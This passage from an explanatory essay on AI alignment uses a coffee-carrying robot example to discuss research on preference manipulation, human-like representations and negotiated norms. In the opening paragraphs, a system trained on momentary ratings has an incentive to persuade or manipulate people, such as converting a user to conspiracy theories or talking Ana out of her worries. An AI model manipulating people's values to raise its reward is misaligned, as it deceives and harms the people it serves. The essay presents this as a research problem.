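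If the robot itself tells Ben about the thesis, it changes what he cares about as well as what he knows. Carroll and colleagues study this kind of influence by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system trained to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans over more than two steps.

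The same incentive can arise with coffee. When Ben is out, Ana's best path is the 1.1-metre one, which scores −2.2. If she stopped worrying about her laptop, the path over it would score −1.6, a gain of 0.6 per trip. Suppose that talking her out of the worry annoys her enough to lose 3 points. Five trips would make up for that loss, so training on her satisfaction would favour a persuasive robot over a careful one. The laptop would be in as much danger as before, and each trip over it would score −4.6 by her original standards.

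Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. If the robot uses Ana's initial standards, it will keep avoiding the laptop even after she has, for good reasons, stopped minding. If it uses her final standards, it is free to persuade her to change them. If it must leave her preferences exactly as they would have been without it, it can hardly teach her anything.

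One of the eight comes closest to answering the objection. It requires the robot's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to hold. Suppose Ana would rate a morning without the robot at −4, whether or not she worries about her laptop. The path over the laptop fails because she would rate it at −4.6 if she worries about the laptop. The 1.1-metre path passes because she would rate it at −2.2 either way. The robot could still tell her how often coffee spills, but it would gain nothing by changing her mind.

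This test can also rule out every useful behaviour. In some of the paper's examples, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can describe manipulation in one story and welcome influence in another. A robot that makes Ana less anxious about her laptop might be manipulating her or relieving her of an exaggerated fear. The difference depends partly on how likely a spill actually is, which can't be determined from her scores.

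### Where resembling people stops helping

A different challenge to copying people is that it may not help a robot learn. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define alignment by comparisons, in the same way as the robot study that used triplets of videos. Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering questions such as "is it closer to this or to that?" If the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of such questions, each answer carries less information. The minimum number of answers the student needs is multiplied by:

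1 / (1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε))

| Disagreement (ε) | Answers needed, compared with a perfect match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 times as many |
| 25% | 5.3 times as many |
| 40% | 34 times as many |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 times as many |

A student who disagrees nine times in ten can reverse every answer and so learn as fast as one who agrees nine times in ten. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which systems learn best from few examples when their alignment with people is high or low, and worst when in between.

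Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 computer vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most humanlike models were the best at learning new image categories from a few examples, and the least humanlike models tended to beat those in the middle. A similar pattern appeared on a set of photographs that most such models get wrong. By one measure of alignment, the five most humanlike models identified 60% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five closest to average and 31% for the five least humanlike.

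These results fit the predicted shape, but they give less support to the explanation for it. In the theory, learning is worst when student and teacher agree on half the questions, but the analysis measured how far each model was from the average model, whose agreement may not have been near 50%. One family of models had very low alignment and learned well, perhaps because of how they were built and trained. Alignment also predicted only about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The study suggests that making a robot's representation slightly more humanlike could make the robot worse at learning, though nobody has shown this for robots.

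The relationship was weaker for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures used to measure alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that in fields such as protein folding, a system should match the underlying physical laws instead of people's representations. Carrying coffee is partly that kind of problem, because whether the coffee spills depends on how the robot's acceleration interacts with the liquid's sloshing, which few people think about. A robot should keep track of that interaction even if Ana and Ben don't. However, Bobu and colleagues' formal objective would penalize the extra feature because it doesn't help recover either person's representation.

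Besides good performance, another reason to match people is that Ana can't easily correct a robot whose representation makes no sense to her. A designer could address this by using whatever features best control the liquid, and people's own features to judge where the coffee may go. That seems right, but it limits what the argument from performance can settle, because the physics of sloshing doesn't determine whether it is worse to carry coffee over a laptop or over someone's lap.

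Sucholutsky and Griffiths also warn that they measured alignment with the combined judgements of a large group, and that these may not represent any individual in it. Similarly, the averaged map of mug paths fitted neither Ana nor Ben.

### Rules for a shared table

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated. The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences. They cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in its favour. If every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. With equal weights, the housemates' totals are −6.2 for the path over the laptop, −7.4 for the path over Ben's lap and −6.4 for the path around both, so the robot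 would narrowly choose to go over the laptop.

But a margin this small means little, because learned scores reflect how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. If Ana followed her preferences more consistently, her learned weights might all be a fifth larger, and the totals would then favour going around both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing one person's good with another's always needs a moral justification, which the mathematics of utility can't provide.

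A norm can avoid much of this comparison. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road even when its passenger is in a hurry. The housemates might similarly agree that the robot must never carry hot drinks over people or their belongings, which leaves only the path around both. Each housemate gets their second choice, and the rule also protects visitors who have never taught the robot anything. People can discuss a rule like this much more easily than weights. Where a system barely affects anyone else, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no great loss in letting each person decide how to run it, so a robot that works only in Ana's room could follow her preferences.

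The housemates might not agree on a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the system could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. They also expect people to agree more easily on norms than on how to rank every outcome or compare everybody's preferences. One way to guess what the housemates would agree to is to find the options that leave everyone better off than having no robot. If Ben also rates a morning without the robot at −4, only the path around both passes this test. If that path were 2.1 metres long, it would score −4.2 and no path would pass. The housemates would then have to change something else, for example by moving the laptop.

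Working out a hypothetical agreement for every trip would take too long. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes less demanding approximations when time or computing power is short, and cites evidence that people also use such shortcuts. A robot might follow the household rule on most mornings and reconsider only when the rule leads to something odd, such as a long detour around an empty laptop bag.

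Others object that an agreed norm can still be a bad one. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that when people with bad values negotiate, the process may simply endorse those values. They want AI to pursue competence and adapt to people's differing values only within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a stricter condition than agreement, under which norms must be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. But somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

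Fixed limits of this kind don't help much in choosing a path, because all three are presumably lawful and none involves deceiving anyone. They matter more for a robot that teaches. Kazeev and Phan rule out deceiving people even for their own good, so the robot could not exaggerate the risk of a spill to make Ben accept the longer route, or understate it to stop Ana worrying.

A robot that follows a norm also still needs to elicit some information. It has to find out whether a mug 20 centimetres to the side of the laptop counts as "over" it. The rule also covers only the concerns the housemates thought of when they made it. If a guest with a tremor comes to stay, the robot could go around every person and object and still frighten the guest by bringing a hot mug too fast.
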